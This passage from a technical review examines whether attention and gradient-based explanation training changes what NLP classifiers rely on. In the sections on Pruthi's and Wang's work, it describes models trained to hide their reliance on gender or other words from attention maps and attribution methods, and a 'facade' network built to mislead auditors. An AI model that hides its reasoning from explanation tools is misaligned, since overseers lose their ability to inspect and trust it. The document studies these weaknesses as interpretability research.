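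Joshi's team measured reliance on particular words more directly in a further experiment on hate speech. They trained on Stormfront posts with a list of group names that the model should ignore, and treated every other word as important. They measured the false positive gap between group names, as Liu and Avci had. The gap fell with the order loss, both on Stormfront (from 1.11 to 0.56) and on two unseen datasets, but rose on all three with the other four losses they tried. High scores for every unlisted word may be a poor training target, and the order loss is the only one that doesn't require them, because it only needs the listed words to score lower.

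### How much depends on the marks?

If the OOD gains came from learning which words matter in each text, rationales written for each text should do better than a general word list. In a second sentiment experiment, Joshi and colleagues replaced each snippet's rationale with a list of about 170,000 entries from two sentiment dictionaries. With input × gradient and mean absolute error, the list gave 92.0% on Amazon, 94.1% on Yelp and 95.8% on film reviews, while the snippet-specific rationales gave 92.0%, 94.6% and 95.5%. The model may therefore have gained general knowledge about sentiment words, which is useful but doesn't require anyone to explain individual labels. On the functional tests, however, the list mostly did worse than the rationales.

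They also varied the share of training texts that had rationales, choosing the texts at random.

| Texts with rationales | Accuracy on film reviews |
|---|---|
| None | 89.8% |
| 5% | 92.4% |
| 15% | 86.2% |
| 50% | 89.8% |
| All | 95.5% |

Accuracy rose, fell and rose again as the number of marked texts increased. It should have kept rising if the marks steadily moved the model's reliance towards better evidence. Choosing texts on which an ordinary model had low importance scores did better, reaching 96.5% accuracy with only 5% of texts marked. That is higher than the accuracy with every text marked, but the differences are small relative to the variation between runs.

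In a timing experiment that started from 1,000 labelled snippets, 30 minutes spent marking existing texts gave about the same OOD accuracy as 24 hours spent labelling new ones. In that time, an annotator could mark an estimated 16 texts or label an estimated 615 new ones. But consistency on the IMDb contrast set barely changed, from 71.8% at the start to 72.2% with the marks and 71.6% with the new labels. After 48 hours, new labels raised it to 77.1%, and labels with marks raised it to 78.7%.

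### Later evidence

In *REFER*, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) trained one network to select words and another to classify the text. They added losses that rewarded agreement with human highlights and made the classifier's confidence depend on the selected words. They claim in the abstract that accuracy improved on data both like and unlike the training set, but their direct comparison with and without the added losses shows almost no benefit.

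| Test set | Accuracy without the added losses | With them |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| MNLI | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| HANS | 67.1% | 66.1% |
| MNLI, edits that change the label | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| MNLI, edits that keep the label | 88.7% | 88.4% |
| 50 MNLI pairs with new highlights | 76.0% | 78.0% |

The one gain amounts to a single extra correct answer. After training, however, deleting the selected words lowered the classifier's confidence more than it had before training, even on MNLI. This is unsurprising because the training losses rewarded it, but it suggests that a model can come to depend more on selected words without becoming more accurate on new data.

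Ferreira and colleagues nearly repeated the sentiment experiment from *ER-TEST*, using the same encoder and training data but 15 runs per design instead of three. Supervising attention with a mean absolute error loss raised average macro F1 on the long film reviews by 2.1 points, to 93.1, whereas the same design had raised accuracy by 6.3 points in the earlier experiment. Gains on three other unseen datasets were between 0.2 and 0.7 points. Much of the average improvement came from fewer bad runs. Scores on unseen datasets did not track how plausible the models' attributions were.

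The original results show a similar pattern on the film reviews, where the standard deviation was 6.8 points with ordinary training and at most 2.0 with any of the six attention losses. Preventing bad runs helps a developer who can train only one model, but the losses could do that by stabilising training in general, without making the model rely on the marked words.

Greater stability may not extend to individual predictions. Kamp and colleagues found that attention supervision did not reliably make models from different runs agree more on the same texts. Average performance improved on only 6 of their 14 tasks with BERT and 8 with ModernBERT, a newer encoder.

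## Can a model obey attention supervision and still use other words?

A model that mixes information between positions can put almost all of its supervised attention on permitted words and still base its prediction on others. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models that behaved this way. They chose tasks that rewarded this behavior, so their results don't measure how often it happens in ordinary rationale training.

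### What a position holds after one layer

For example, an annotator might mark "dull" in the three-token review "dull film !". In a toy two-layer model, each token's vector includes a sentiment score: −1 for "dull", 0 for "film" and +3 for "!", perhaps because exclamation marks were common in positive training reviews. The model predicts positive if its final score is above zero.

Layer one replaces each score with the average of all three:

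(−1 + 0 + 3) / 3 = 0.67

Layer two then puts all of its attention on the position of "dull". It finds 0.67 there, so the model predicts positive.

| Model | Input | Final score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With averaging | dull film ! | 0.67 | positive |
| With averaging | dull film | −0.5 | negative |
| Without averaging | dull film ! | −1 | negative |
| Without averaging | dull film | −1 | negative |

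Layer two's attention matches the rationale perfectly in all four rows, so the explanation loss is zero. But in the model with averaging, the positive prediction comes from "!", and deleting that token reverses the prediction. Attention to the position of "dull" is attention to the word itself only in the model without averaging.

After the averaging, it doesn't even matter where layer two attends, because every position holds 0.67. The explanation loss could move the attention anywhere without affecting the classification loss. (The vectors would need other numbers that still differ between positions, or layer two couldn't single out "dull".)

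### Residual connections and unsupervised layers

In each BERT layer, a residual connection adds the token's vector from before the attention step to the output of that step, which preserves some information about the original word.

Suppose layer one adds the average to each score. The score for "dull" becomes −1 + 0.67 = −0.33, and a final layer that reads only this position predicts negative. A second such mixing layer raises the score for "dull" to +1, and the prediction becomes positive. Without "!", the score would be −2.5. The residual connections slow the mixing, but a few more layers can make up for that.

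Estimates of how much mixing happens in practice depend on the method used. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) splits the output of each attention block into a part from the token's own vector and a part from the other tokens. The other tokens' share averaged 19% in BERT-base, compared with 97% when measured by attention weights alone. The lower figure does not by itself justify treating a position as its word, because it is an average for a single block, BERT-base has 12 such blocks, and the measurement leaves out the feed-forward network in each layer.

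*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used gradients to trace BERT's vectors back to the input. The word at a position accounted for a median of 30.6% of its vector after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. These shares are lower than those Kobayashi's team found, partly because Brunner and Liu's team counted every other word's contribution separately. Kobayashi's team measured the other words' combined effect, in which contributions can cancel out.

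Brunner and colleagues could still identify the original word from 93% of the vectors in the last layer. A vector can therefore be recognisable as "dull" and also carry a good deal of information about neighbouring words. A model needs such vectors to attend to "dull" but use "!". Both studies looked at pretrained models without attention supervision, so they establish only that models have the opportunity to do this.

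Residual connections also let information reach the classifier without passing through the supervised attention. Suppose a head in a lower layer copies the +3 from "!" into the CLS vector. The last layer attends only to "dull", which still holds −1, and the residual connection adds the 3 already at CLS. The result is 2, so the model predicts positive even though the vector at "dull" contains nothing about "!". An explanation loss can reduce the attention that CLS gives to itself, but the residual connection adds the old CLS vector regardless of the attention weights. An unsupervised head in the last layer could also read "!" directly. Ferreira and colleagues found that supervising last-layer attention made attributions more plausible only in that layer, which fits this explanation.

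On long texts, a head's attention weights can also change without affecting its output, as Brunner's team proved. Each head in BERT produces a vector with at most 64 independent dimensions. If a text has n tokens and n is greater than 65, the weights can therefore shift in at least n − 65 independent directions while still summing to 1 and giving the same output. For a film review of 489 tokens, that is at least 424 directions. The weights must also stay positive, so they can't necessarily reach the annotator's pattern this way. But part of any change in attention on a long text may have no effect on the prediction.

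### Is attention an explanation?

The wider debate over attention began with models trained without attention supervision. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if very different attention weights would give the same prediction, the original weights can't explain why the model made it. Most of their experiments used a single attention layer on top of a BiLSTM, which reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word.

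In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace kept the vectors of a trained model fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one test, they shuffled the weights at random, 100 times per text. In another, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original attention highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", with effectively the same output. They found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was in medical records, where a few words were decisive for a diabetes diagnosis and moving attention away from them changed the output.

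Jain and Wallace also compared attention with input gradients. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two word rankings agree completely and averages 0 when they are unrelated. The second model processes each word separately before the attention layer. Each range spans the values for different labels.

| Dataset | BiLSTM | Words processed separately |
|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 |
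| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Anaemia records | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |
| Natural language inference | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 |

Attention weights and gradients agreed more on every dataset when each word's vector held no information about the other words. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are an imperfect measure of importance, but this result supports their suspicion that the mismatch arises because vectors mix information from several words. If so, training the attention weights wouldn't fix it.

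In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the network that computes them. Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights separately for each text, which doesn't show that any one model would produce all of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one valid explanation without being the only one.

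They therefore trained complete models to match an ordinary model's predictions while making their attention as different as possible. This worked on all four datasets with little or no loss of F1, although attention differed less than the per-text searches had suggested.

Next, they took the attention weights from each LSTM and fixed them in a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the attended words contain the evidence, the simpler network should do well too. The figures are F1 scores.

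| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Simple network, same weights | LSTM with altered attention | Simple network, same weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.753 | 0.690 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.824 | 0.815 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention picks out useful words and that the altered attention mostly doesn't. This is a fair defence of attention in an ordinarily trained model, but the last two columns give reason for caution about attention supervision. On IMDB, the LSTM scored 0.905 while attending to words that gave the simple network only 0.700. The LSTM was probably using context mixed into the attended vectors, much as the toy model used "!" through the position of "dull".

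They also found that forcing attention to be equal on all words barely lowered F1 on SST, from 0.831 to 0.822. When a model's performance depends so little on attention, an explanation loss can rearrange the attention weights with almost no effect on performance. SST is one of the main datasets for rationale training.

*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) extended the method of altering attention to question answering and natural language inference, where it failed to produce different attention. Attention may be harder to change when a model has to relate two texts to each other.

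Attention can also be nearly the same when a model's behaviour differs. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a language model that had been told not to use a particular word. Where the model was likely to use the word, attention to the forbidden word averaged 0.011 when the model used it and 0.012 when it didn't.

### Training attention away from words the model needs

Pruthi and colleagues tested the loophole directly. (This is separate work from the teacher and student experiments, which Pruthi also led.) They chose words that a model needed for high accuracy, declared them impermissible, and added this penalty to the classification loss:

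−λ ln(1 − total attention on impermissible words)

With λ at 1, the penalty is 4.6 when the impermissible words have 99% of the attention and 0.01 when they have 1%. This penalty resembles attention supervision, with the impermissible words in place of the unmarked ones.

There were four tasks:

- **Occupation:** decide whether a biography describes a surgeon or another physician. The impermissible words reveal gender, and the team adjusted the data so that gender predicted occupation.
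- **Gender:** label a biography by its pronouns, which are impermissible.
- **Sentiment:** classify an SST snippet followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia. The whole snippet is impermissible.
- **Admission:** predict from a reference letter whether a graduate school accepted the student. The student's rank and percentile are impermissible.

They trained a BiLSTM, BERT, and a model with attention directly on word vectors. "Words removed" is the accuracy of a model trained with the impermissible words deleted or anonymised. The other cells give accuracy, then the share of attention on those words, both in per cent. The penalised models use λ = 1, and BERT's attention figures are averages over heads.

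| Task | Model | Words removed | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Word vectors | 93.8 | 96.3 / 51.4 | 96.2 / 1.3 |
| Occupation | BiLSTM | 93.3 | 96.4 / 50.3 | 96.7 / under 0.01 |
| Occupation | BERT | 95.0 | 97.2 / 13.9 | 97.2 / under 0.001 |
| Gender | Word vectors | 66.8 | 100 / 99.2 | 99.2 / 0.8 |
| Gender | BiLSTM | 63.3 | 100 / 96.8 | 100 / under 0.001 |
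| Gender | BERT | 72.8 | 100 / 80.8 | 99.9 / under 0.001 |
| Sentiment | Word vectors | 48.9 | 70.7 / 48.4 | 48.4 / 8.7 |
| Sentiment | BiLSTM | 49.1 | 76.9 / 77.7 | 61.0 / 0.07 |
| Sentiment | BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 / 59.0 | 90.6 / under 0.001 |
| Admission | Word vectors | 74.2 | 77.5 / 2.3 | 76.9 / 0.1 |
| Admission | BiLSTM | 74.7 | 77.5 / 4.9 | 74.2 / under 0.01 |
| Admission | BERT | 68.2 | 74.7 / 2.6 | 75.2 / under 0.01 |

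The Wikipedia sentence contains no information about the film, so a model that ignored the snippet could only guess the sentiment. BERT got 90.6% right with almost no measured attention on the snippet.

To see how the information got through, Pruthi's team set the attention on pronouns to zero in the trained gender models. The BiLSTM still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, so its recurrent layer must have copied the gender information into the vectors of neighbouring words. The accuracy of the model without contextualisation fell to about 50%, because it could get that information only by attending to the pronouns themselves.

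But that model had been 99.2% accurate with 0.8% of its attention on the pronouns. Training had made the pronouns' vectors much larger, which compensated for their small weights. In the three-token example, suppose "dull" has 99% of the attention and "!" has 1%. If training raises the score of "!" from 3 to 300, the output is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 300, or about 2, and the prediction is positive. So even without contextualisation, a model can rely heavily on a word that has a low attention weight.

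For BERT, the team had already stopped permissible words from copying information from impermissible ones. The two groups couldn't attend to each other in any layer, and no word could attend to CLS, so the information must have reached CLS directly from the impermissible words. The paper doesn't specify whether the penalty covered attention from CLS in every layer. If it covered only the last layer, CLS could have picked up the information in lower layers and carried it forward through the residual connection, which would explain the result. Inspecting heads one at a time wouldn't have revealed the model's reliance on impermissible words, because a version that penalised the head with the most attention on the snippet had 90.2% accuracy and also put under 0.001% of its attention on the snippet.

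The penalty sometimes reduced reliance on the penalized words. On the sentiment task, the model with plain word vectors fell to chance and the BiLSTM lost 16 points. On admissions, the BiLSTM did no better than one trained without the ranks and percentiles. Pruthi's team suspect that the smaller models lacked the capacity to satisfy both losses on the sentiment task. If so, large models, which developers are most likely to train, can more easily satisfy the penalty while still using the penalized words.

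The altered attention also misled people. Three graduate students judged 50 occupation predictions for each type of attention. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention and none when they saw altered attention, although both models used gender.

Rationale training usually pushes a model less toward using other words, because the marked words are meant to be good evidence for the label. But if the model already uses "plot", training does little to change that once its attention matches the marks.

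### Deeper mixing makes attention harder to match

Contextualisation can also make it harder for attention to match the human marks. In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers with one, three or five BiLSTM layers below the attention layer. They used e-SNLI, HateXplain and a set of restaurant reviews with human highlights. They tried supervising attention with human marks or with an automatic target based mostly on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and they also tried penalising attention spread over many words.

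With one BiLSTM layer, supervising attention with human rationales made it more plausible on all three datasets. Classification performance fell only on e-SNLI, a drop Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the highlighting instructions. Adding layers improved classification but made attention less plausible with every technique, and depth had a larger effect than the choice of technique.

They suggest that deeper layers keep what is useful for classification and lose what distinguishes one token from another. The toy model is an extreme case. If its vectors held only the sentiment score, averaging would make all three identical, and the attention layer would have to weight them equally.

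Nguyen's team doubt that attention in deep transformers can be plausible, and they found no promising layer or head in preliminary tests of BERT-like models. But Eilertsen and colleagues trained many heads to match human rationales about equally well. Residual connections may explain the difference, since they help keep words identifiable through many layers. This would make BERT's attention easy to supervise, but for the reasons above, it would also be easy to do so without changing what the model relies on.

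### Which designs would make attention binding?

Supervising attention would limit which words a model can use if all information had to pass through the attention layer and each vector weighted there came only from its own word. In addition, either the size of the vectors would need a limit or very small attention weights would have to become exactly zero.

Processing each word separately meets the first two conditions. When Wiegreffe and Pinter let their simple network learn its own attention, its F1 was 0.014 below the LSTM's on SST and IMDB, 0.018 below on anaemia and 0.076 below on diabetes. Jain and Wallace report that networks without recurrence were comparable to recurrent ones at classification but markedly worse at question answering. The gap is much larger when the simple network is compared with a modern encoder. It scored 0.817 on SST, while Ferreira and colleagues' ordinarily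 trained encoder reached a macro F1 of 0.944. Some of that gap comes from pretraining, and the two scores are calculated slightly differently.

An option with fewer drawbacks is to process each sentence separately, which still lets words interact within a sentence. Zhang and colleagues did this, and their supervised network was more accurate than the alternatives they tested. A sentence with a low weight and a large vector can matter more than one with a high weight, so they go too far in stating that the sentences with the highest weights are "by construction" the ones the model relied on most. Still, with this design, one sentence's content can't be attributed to another.

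Hard attention, which DeYoung and colleagues describe as an alternative to soft weights, uses a selector to pick some words and gives the classifier only those. Nguyen's team note that accuracy tends to fall as the selection gets smaller, because the classifier loses the surrounding context. Deleted words can't influence the classifier directly, but the selector still receives the full text, so its choice of words can carry information about the deleted ones. If "!" were more common in positive reviews, and the selector picked "film" whenever the text contained "!" and "dull" otherwise, the classifier could learn to treat "film" as a sign of a positive review.

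Developers can also keep the context and train each vector to stay closer to its own word. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) tests several objectives for this. With one called tying, shuffling the attention weights lowered the score on SST by 18.0 points, compared with 5.0 for the ordinary model. Tying lowered the score before shuffling by only 0.7 points, from 84.2 to 83.5. On AG News, a set of news articles, shuffling lowered the score by 14.6 points with tying and 3.9 without it, while tying lowered the score before shuffling by 0.9. The predictions depended more on where attention fell, but the vectors could still contain some context, so the model could still use words that received little attention.

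## Can a model obey an attribution penalty and still use other words?

A classifier can have almost no gradient on a word and still depend on it heavily. Researchers have deliberately built text classifiers like this, and two simpler ways to do it follow from basic calculus. There is less evidence about whether ordinary training with an attribution penalty produces such models. Training alone doesn't seem to produce models that hide this reliance in elaborate ways, but it can easily lower the penalty while leaving much of the reliance in place.

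### A second network that takes over the gradients

In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) combined a BERT classifier with a small extra network they call a facade. They trained the facade to have large gradients on words they chose and to give every label nearly the same score, then added its output to the classifier's. The original classifier still determines the label, but most of the gradient comes from the facade. They could also merge the two sets of weights into one network with the dimensions of BERT-large, which makes the addition hard to spot.

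A function can be nearly constant and still have a steep slope. Suppose the score for "negative" is 4s, where s is 1 if "plot" is present and 0 if it is absent. A facade adds 0.01 × sin(1000(t − 1)), where t does the same for "the". This term never changes the score by more than 0.01, but its slope at t = 1 is 10. Gradient attributions, rescaled to sum to 1, would give "the" 71% and "plot" 29%. Yet deleting "the" changes the score by 0.008, while deleting "plot" changes it by 4. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) uses the same kind of small, rapid wave to show that two models can have nearly identical losses and very different gradients.

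One of Wang and colleagues' facades directed attribution to stop words. The table gives validation accuracy (F1 for question answering) and the percentage of the time a stop word had the highest attribution, before and after they added it.

| Task | Accuracy or F1 | Stop word first, by gradient | Stop word first, by integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST) | 92.7 → 92.2 | 13.9 → 97.2 | 10.0 → 10.0 |
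| Inference (SNLI) | 90.7 → 90.4 | 5.1 → 79.2 | 4.0 → 3.9 |
| Question answering (SQuAD) | 85.2 → 83.3 | 12.1 → 40.8 | 7.9 → 13.6 |
| Occupation from biography | 95.9 → 95.5 | 2.9 → 87.9 | 2.9 → 6.7 |

The merged models made the same prediction as the originals on 99% of the sentiment texts and 98% of the inference pairs. Another facade, which drew attribution to the first word of the text, gave that word the highest attribution in at least 97% of cases on every task except question answering, where the figure was 49%. The method also worked on an LSTM.

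The occupation task was much like the one Pruthi and colleagues had used, with data in which gender predicted occupation. Gender pronouns originally had 15% more gradient attribution than the average word. With a facade, they had 56% less, and the classifier's accuracy barely changed. The team reused the facade from the sentiment task instead of training a new one.

Integrated gradients mostly withstood the manipulation. In the toy example, the attribution for "the" is the total change in the score as t goes from 0 to 1, which is 0.008 however steep the wave is in between. But when Wang and colleagues first trained the original sentiment classifier to have small gradients on all words, integrated gradients ranked a stop word highest in 46.7% of texts. The same preparation had almost no effect on the inference task, where the figure was 6.2%.

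Wang and colleagues wanted to mislead an auditor, but a facade could also satisfy an explanation loss. If its large gradients fell on the marked words, it would lower any loss that compares each word's share of the attribution with the human marks. It wouldn't lower Ross and colleagues' penalty, which squares the gradient on each irrelevant word without dividing by a total. A wave on "plot" would lower that penalty. Subtracting 0.004 × sin(1000(s − 1)) from the score makes its slope at s = 1 exactly zero, but deleting "plot" still lowers the score by about 4.

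### Adding the same amount to every logit

A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each label and then converts the logits to probabilities with a softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding the same function g(x) to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g(x)). But it changes the gradient of each logit by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

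Suppose the logits are 2s for "negative" and −2s for "positive", and g is −2s.

| | Logit for "negative" | Logit for "positive" | p(negative) with "plot" | p(negative) without it | Gradient of the "negative" logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2s | −2s | 0.98 | 0.5 | 2 |
| After | 0 | −4s | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0 |

A penalty on the gradient of the predicted label's logit falls to zero on this text, but the model gives exactly the same probabilities as before on every input.

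Training could produce a partial version of this loophole by changing only the last layer. Suppose a larger model, in which other words matter too, predicts "negative" for 80% of the reviews that contain "plot". If the slopes are 2 for the "negative" logit and −2 for the "positive" logit, the squared gradient of the predicted label's logit averages 4. Adding −1.2s to both logits changes the slopes to 0.8 and −3.2, and the average falls to 2.56. The classification loss stays the same because the probabilities don't change.

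Log-probabilities are immune. Since

ln pₖ = zₖ − ln Σ exp(zⱼ)

adding g to every logit raises both terms on the right by g, and the two increases cancel. This protects the penalty of Ross and colleagues. The difference between two logits, which Kennedy and colleagues used, is safe for the same reason. Penalising the gradients of both logits also limits the damage: the two slopes must still differ by 4, so the sum of their squares can't fall below 8.

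### When confidence hides a word's effect

A model can also have a tiny gradient simply because it is very sure of its answer. Let the probability of "negative" be

p = sigmoid(10s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10s))

With "plot" present, s = 1 and p is 0.99995. Without it, s = 0 and p is 0.5. The gradient of p at s = 1 is 10 × p × (1 − p), or about 0.0005. Judged by this gradient, "plot" looks nearly irrelevant, although it is the only word that moves p away from 0.5.

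The size of the penalty depends on which quantity the training program differentiates.

| Quantity | Gradient at s = 1 | Squared gradient |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.00045 | 0.0000002 |
| ln p | 0.00045 | 0.0000002 |
| ln p + ln(1 − p) | −10 | 100 |
| Difference between the logits (10s) | 10 | 100 |

The gradient of ln p is 10(1 − p), which vanishes as p approaches 1. By the formula given earlier, the gradient of the sum over both labels is 10(1 − 2p), which stays close to −10. So taking logarithms is not enough by itself, and the penalty also has to include the label that the model rejects.

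Penalising the gradient of p can even reward reliance on the wrong word. If training doubles the weight on "plot", so that p = sigmoid(20s), the gradient at s = 1 falls from 0.00045 to 0.00000004. The classification loss also favours a larger weight whenever "plot" predicts the training label. This can happen without a hidden network, because it requires only a confident model, which ordinary training often produces.

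Dividing each word's attribution by the total would also remove this problem, because the factor p(1 − p) is the same for every word. But it would make the penalty easier to satisfy with a facade, because a facade inflates the total. Neither remedy helps when the logits themselves are flat around the training texts, as in the earlier example where the score stopped rising at x = 0.5.

### Does ordinary training find these solutions?

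These constructions don't show what a model will do when a developer adds an attribution penalty and trains it in the usual way. Wang and colleagues trained the facade with its own objective and joined it to a finished classifier. When they instead tried to manipulate a text model's gradients directly, by training the whole model at once, accuracy noticeably suffered. They describe these experiments as preliminary and give no figures. But *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) altered trained image classifiers so that their explanations became misleading. Both efforts were meant to deceive, whereas rationale training only rewards a low explanation loss, however the model reaches it.

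In text classifiers, penalties on integrated gradients and occlusion have changed predictions as well as attributions. The toxicity classifier that Liu and Avci trained gave nearly equal scores to "I am gay" and "I am straight", which would not happen if the penalty had changed only the attributions. The evidence for penalties on plain gradients is weaker. The models that Ghaeini and colleagues trained met the gradient requirement almost perfectly, but their reliance on the words that people had marked rose much less.

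Ferreira and colleagues report that ordinary joint training barely lowered an explanation loss based on input × gradient. When they forced the loss down, scores from other attribution methods also moved towards the rationales, and classification got worse. A model that changed its attributions but still relied on other words would have lowered the loss without either side effect, so their models probably weren't doing this. They concluded that models trained on top-layer attention were. In most of their comparisons on images, Chen and colleagues also found that attribution methods not used in training agreed better with human-marked regions, but they don't treat such overlap as proof of causal reliance.

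Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) give the clearest example of training that satisfies a gradient penalty without achieving the intended result, in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*. They trained a small network to classify points in a plane, where only horizontal position should matter, and penalised the vertical gradient at each training point. The boundary between the two classes was vertical beside every training point but curved elsewhere. Moving a point up or down could therefore change its predicted label, even though the network satisfied the penalty.

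They then used images with a handwritten digit in one half and a coloured decoy in the other. The decoy revealed the digit during training and pointed to a wrong digit at test time. An ordinary network got 15.1% of the test images right, one trained with a gradient penalty got 72.5%, and one trained to withstand changes to the decoy got 68.1%.

| Training | Typical gradient on the decoy | As a share of the gradient on the digit | Test accuracy |
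|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 0.0023 | 0.26 | 72.5% |
| Resistance to changes | 6.7 | 0.05 | 68.1% |

The decoy's gradient was nearly 3,000 times smaller in the first network than in the second, but the two networks had similar accuracy. This is partly because the penalty also shrank the gradient on the digit. Some of the remaining errors may come from poor use of the digit rather than reliance on the decoy, and accuracy alone can't distinguish these causes.

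### Training against changes to irrelevant inputs

Heo and colleagues propose to alter the irrelevant inputs during training and require the model to get the right answer anyway. Their loss is

loss(x) + α × max loss(x + ε ⊙ m)

where m is 1 for irrelevant inputs and 0 for the rest, so the change ε affects only the irrelevant ones. The maximum is over all changes of up to a chosen size κ. Unlike a gradient, this term measures what happens when an input moves a real distance, so a flat spot at the training example can't satisfy it.

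They support the idea with two theorems about Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth functions. The function they study has two inputs, one of which is the irrelevant feature. They show that even if the fitted function has zero slope along that feature at every training point, moving the feature by δ still changes the output by at least an amount proportional to δ × α/β. Here α and β are settings of the method, separate from the α in the loss, and a small α/β means a very smooth function. A gradient penalty therefore works across all inputs only if the function is smooth everywhere, which may also prevent it from fitting the relevant feature.

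For training against changes, they derive an upper bound instead:

change in output ≤ 2C × (α/β) × δₘₐₓ × fₘₐₓ

The last two factors are the largest shift of the irrelevant feature and the largest output. C measures the gaps in training as the greatest distance, along the irrelevant feature, from any possible input to the nearest input on which the model has a low loss. If training covers the whole range, C and the bound are both zero without extra smoothing.

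The proof of the first theorem relies on approximations, and neither theorem covers a deep network, so they are more useful as an explanation than as a guarantee. Heo and colleagues also analyse a two-layer network in which each unit outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. A unit that is off at a training example adds nothing to the gradient there, but it can switch on when an irrelevant input changes. The possible change in output grows with the size of the weights, so this analysis also supports shrinking them if gradients are the only constraint.

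Finding the worst change exactly is too hard for a large network, so they tried three approximations. The first averages the loss over random changes. The second takes seven gradient steps towards a damaging change. The third, interval bound propagation, computes limits on the output over the whole permitted range, but they recommend it only for small networks. They also combined each of the last two with a gradient penalty.

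They tested the methods on the decoy images and two real tasks. One is recognising diseased leaves, where models had used the background. The other is recognising skin cancer, where about half of the harmless lesions appear next to a coloured patch. The table gives percentage accuracy on the worst-performing group of test images, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Decoy digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
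|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random changes | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Gradient search | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Interval bounds | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| Gradient search and penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| Interval bounds and penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

The combination does far better than its parts on the decoy images, which Heo and colleagues made harder because all methods did equally well on an earlier version. The gains elsewhere are smaller. On the leaves, gradient search alone did slightly better than the combination, although they write that combining methods helped on every dataset. On the skin lesions, the gradient penalty's score had a standard deviation of 7.4 points between runs, so the gap between it and the combined methods is uncertain.

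Removing the patch from the harmless lesions gives a more direct test of reliance. Accuracy on these images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% with gradient search and from 99.6% to 82.5% with interval bounds and the penalty. Both networks still used the patch, though these figures also varied widely between runs.

A small transformer trained on the decoy images averaged 10.0% accuracy with ordinary training, 19.0% with supervised attention maps and 64.6% with gradient search. Adding attention supervision to the search gave 63.1%, no better than the search alone.

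The extra accuracy requires longer training. On the skin lesion data, training took 2.3 times as long as usual with the gradient penalty, 4.9 times with gradient search and 7.0 times with both.

All of these results are for images, except those for points in a plane. A small change to a pixel gives another plausible image, but a small change to a word's vector usually doesn't give another word. Masking or replacing the irrelevant words would be more natural for text. The occlusion penalty of Kennedy and colleagues is similar, but masking words one at a time can miss words the model relies on. If the model needs either "plot" or "story", its output won't change when only one of them is masked.

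Texts may also contain too many irrelevant inputs for this kind of training. Heo and colleagues analyze a linear model with D irrelevant features that each reveal the answer exactly, and one relevant feature that reveals it with noise of variance 1/K. Training with random changes of variance 1 to the irrelevant features gives the relevant feature a weight of K/(K + D). If K is 10, that weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant feature and 0.10 with 90, because the model can average the irrelevant features and largely cancel out the random changes. Searching for the worst change avoids this problem in principle, but the search gets harder as the number of inputs grows. A short list of group names is therefore a more promising target than every unmarked word in a long film review.

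## Do attribution methods that were not trained agree that reliance changed?

One way to test whether reliance changed is to train a classifier with one attribution method and then inspect it with others. If the model now relies more on "dull" and "lifeless", the other methods should also give those words higher scores. Ferreira and colleagues built their study around this test and found that ordinary attention supervision changed the supervised attention and very little else. Scores from every method moved towards the human marks only when they forced a global explanation loss close to its minimum, and those classifiers were less accurate.

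### What each method measures

Top-layer attention is the only local method in the study. The others are global, which means they cover the whole network.

Attention rollout comes from Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. It averages each layer's attention matrix A over the heads, mixes it with the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

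Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

R = Â⁽ᴸ⁾ × … × Â⁽²⁾ × Â⁽¹⁾

Each entry of R sums the weights of all paths from an input word to a position, where a path's weight is the product of the attention weights along it.

The earlier toy model of "dull film !" (scores −1, 0 and +3) shows the difference. In this version, the first layer adds the average of the three scores to each one, and the final layer uses only the result for "dull", which is −0.33.

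| Method | dull | film | ! |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 1 | 0 | 0 |
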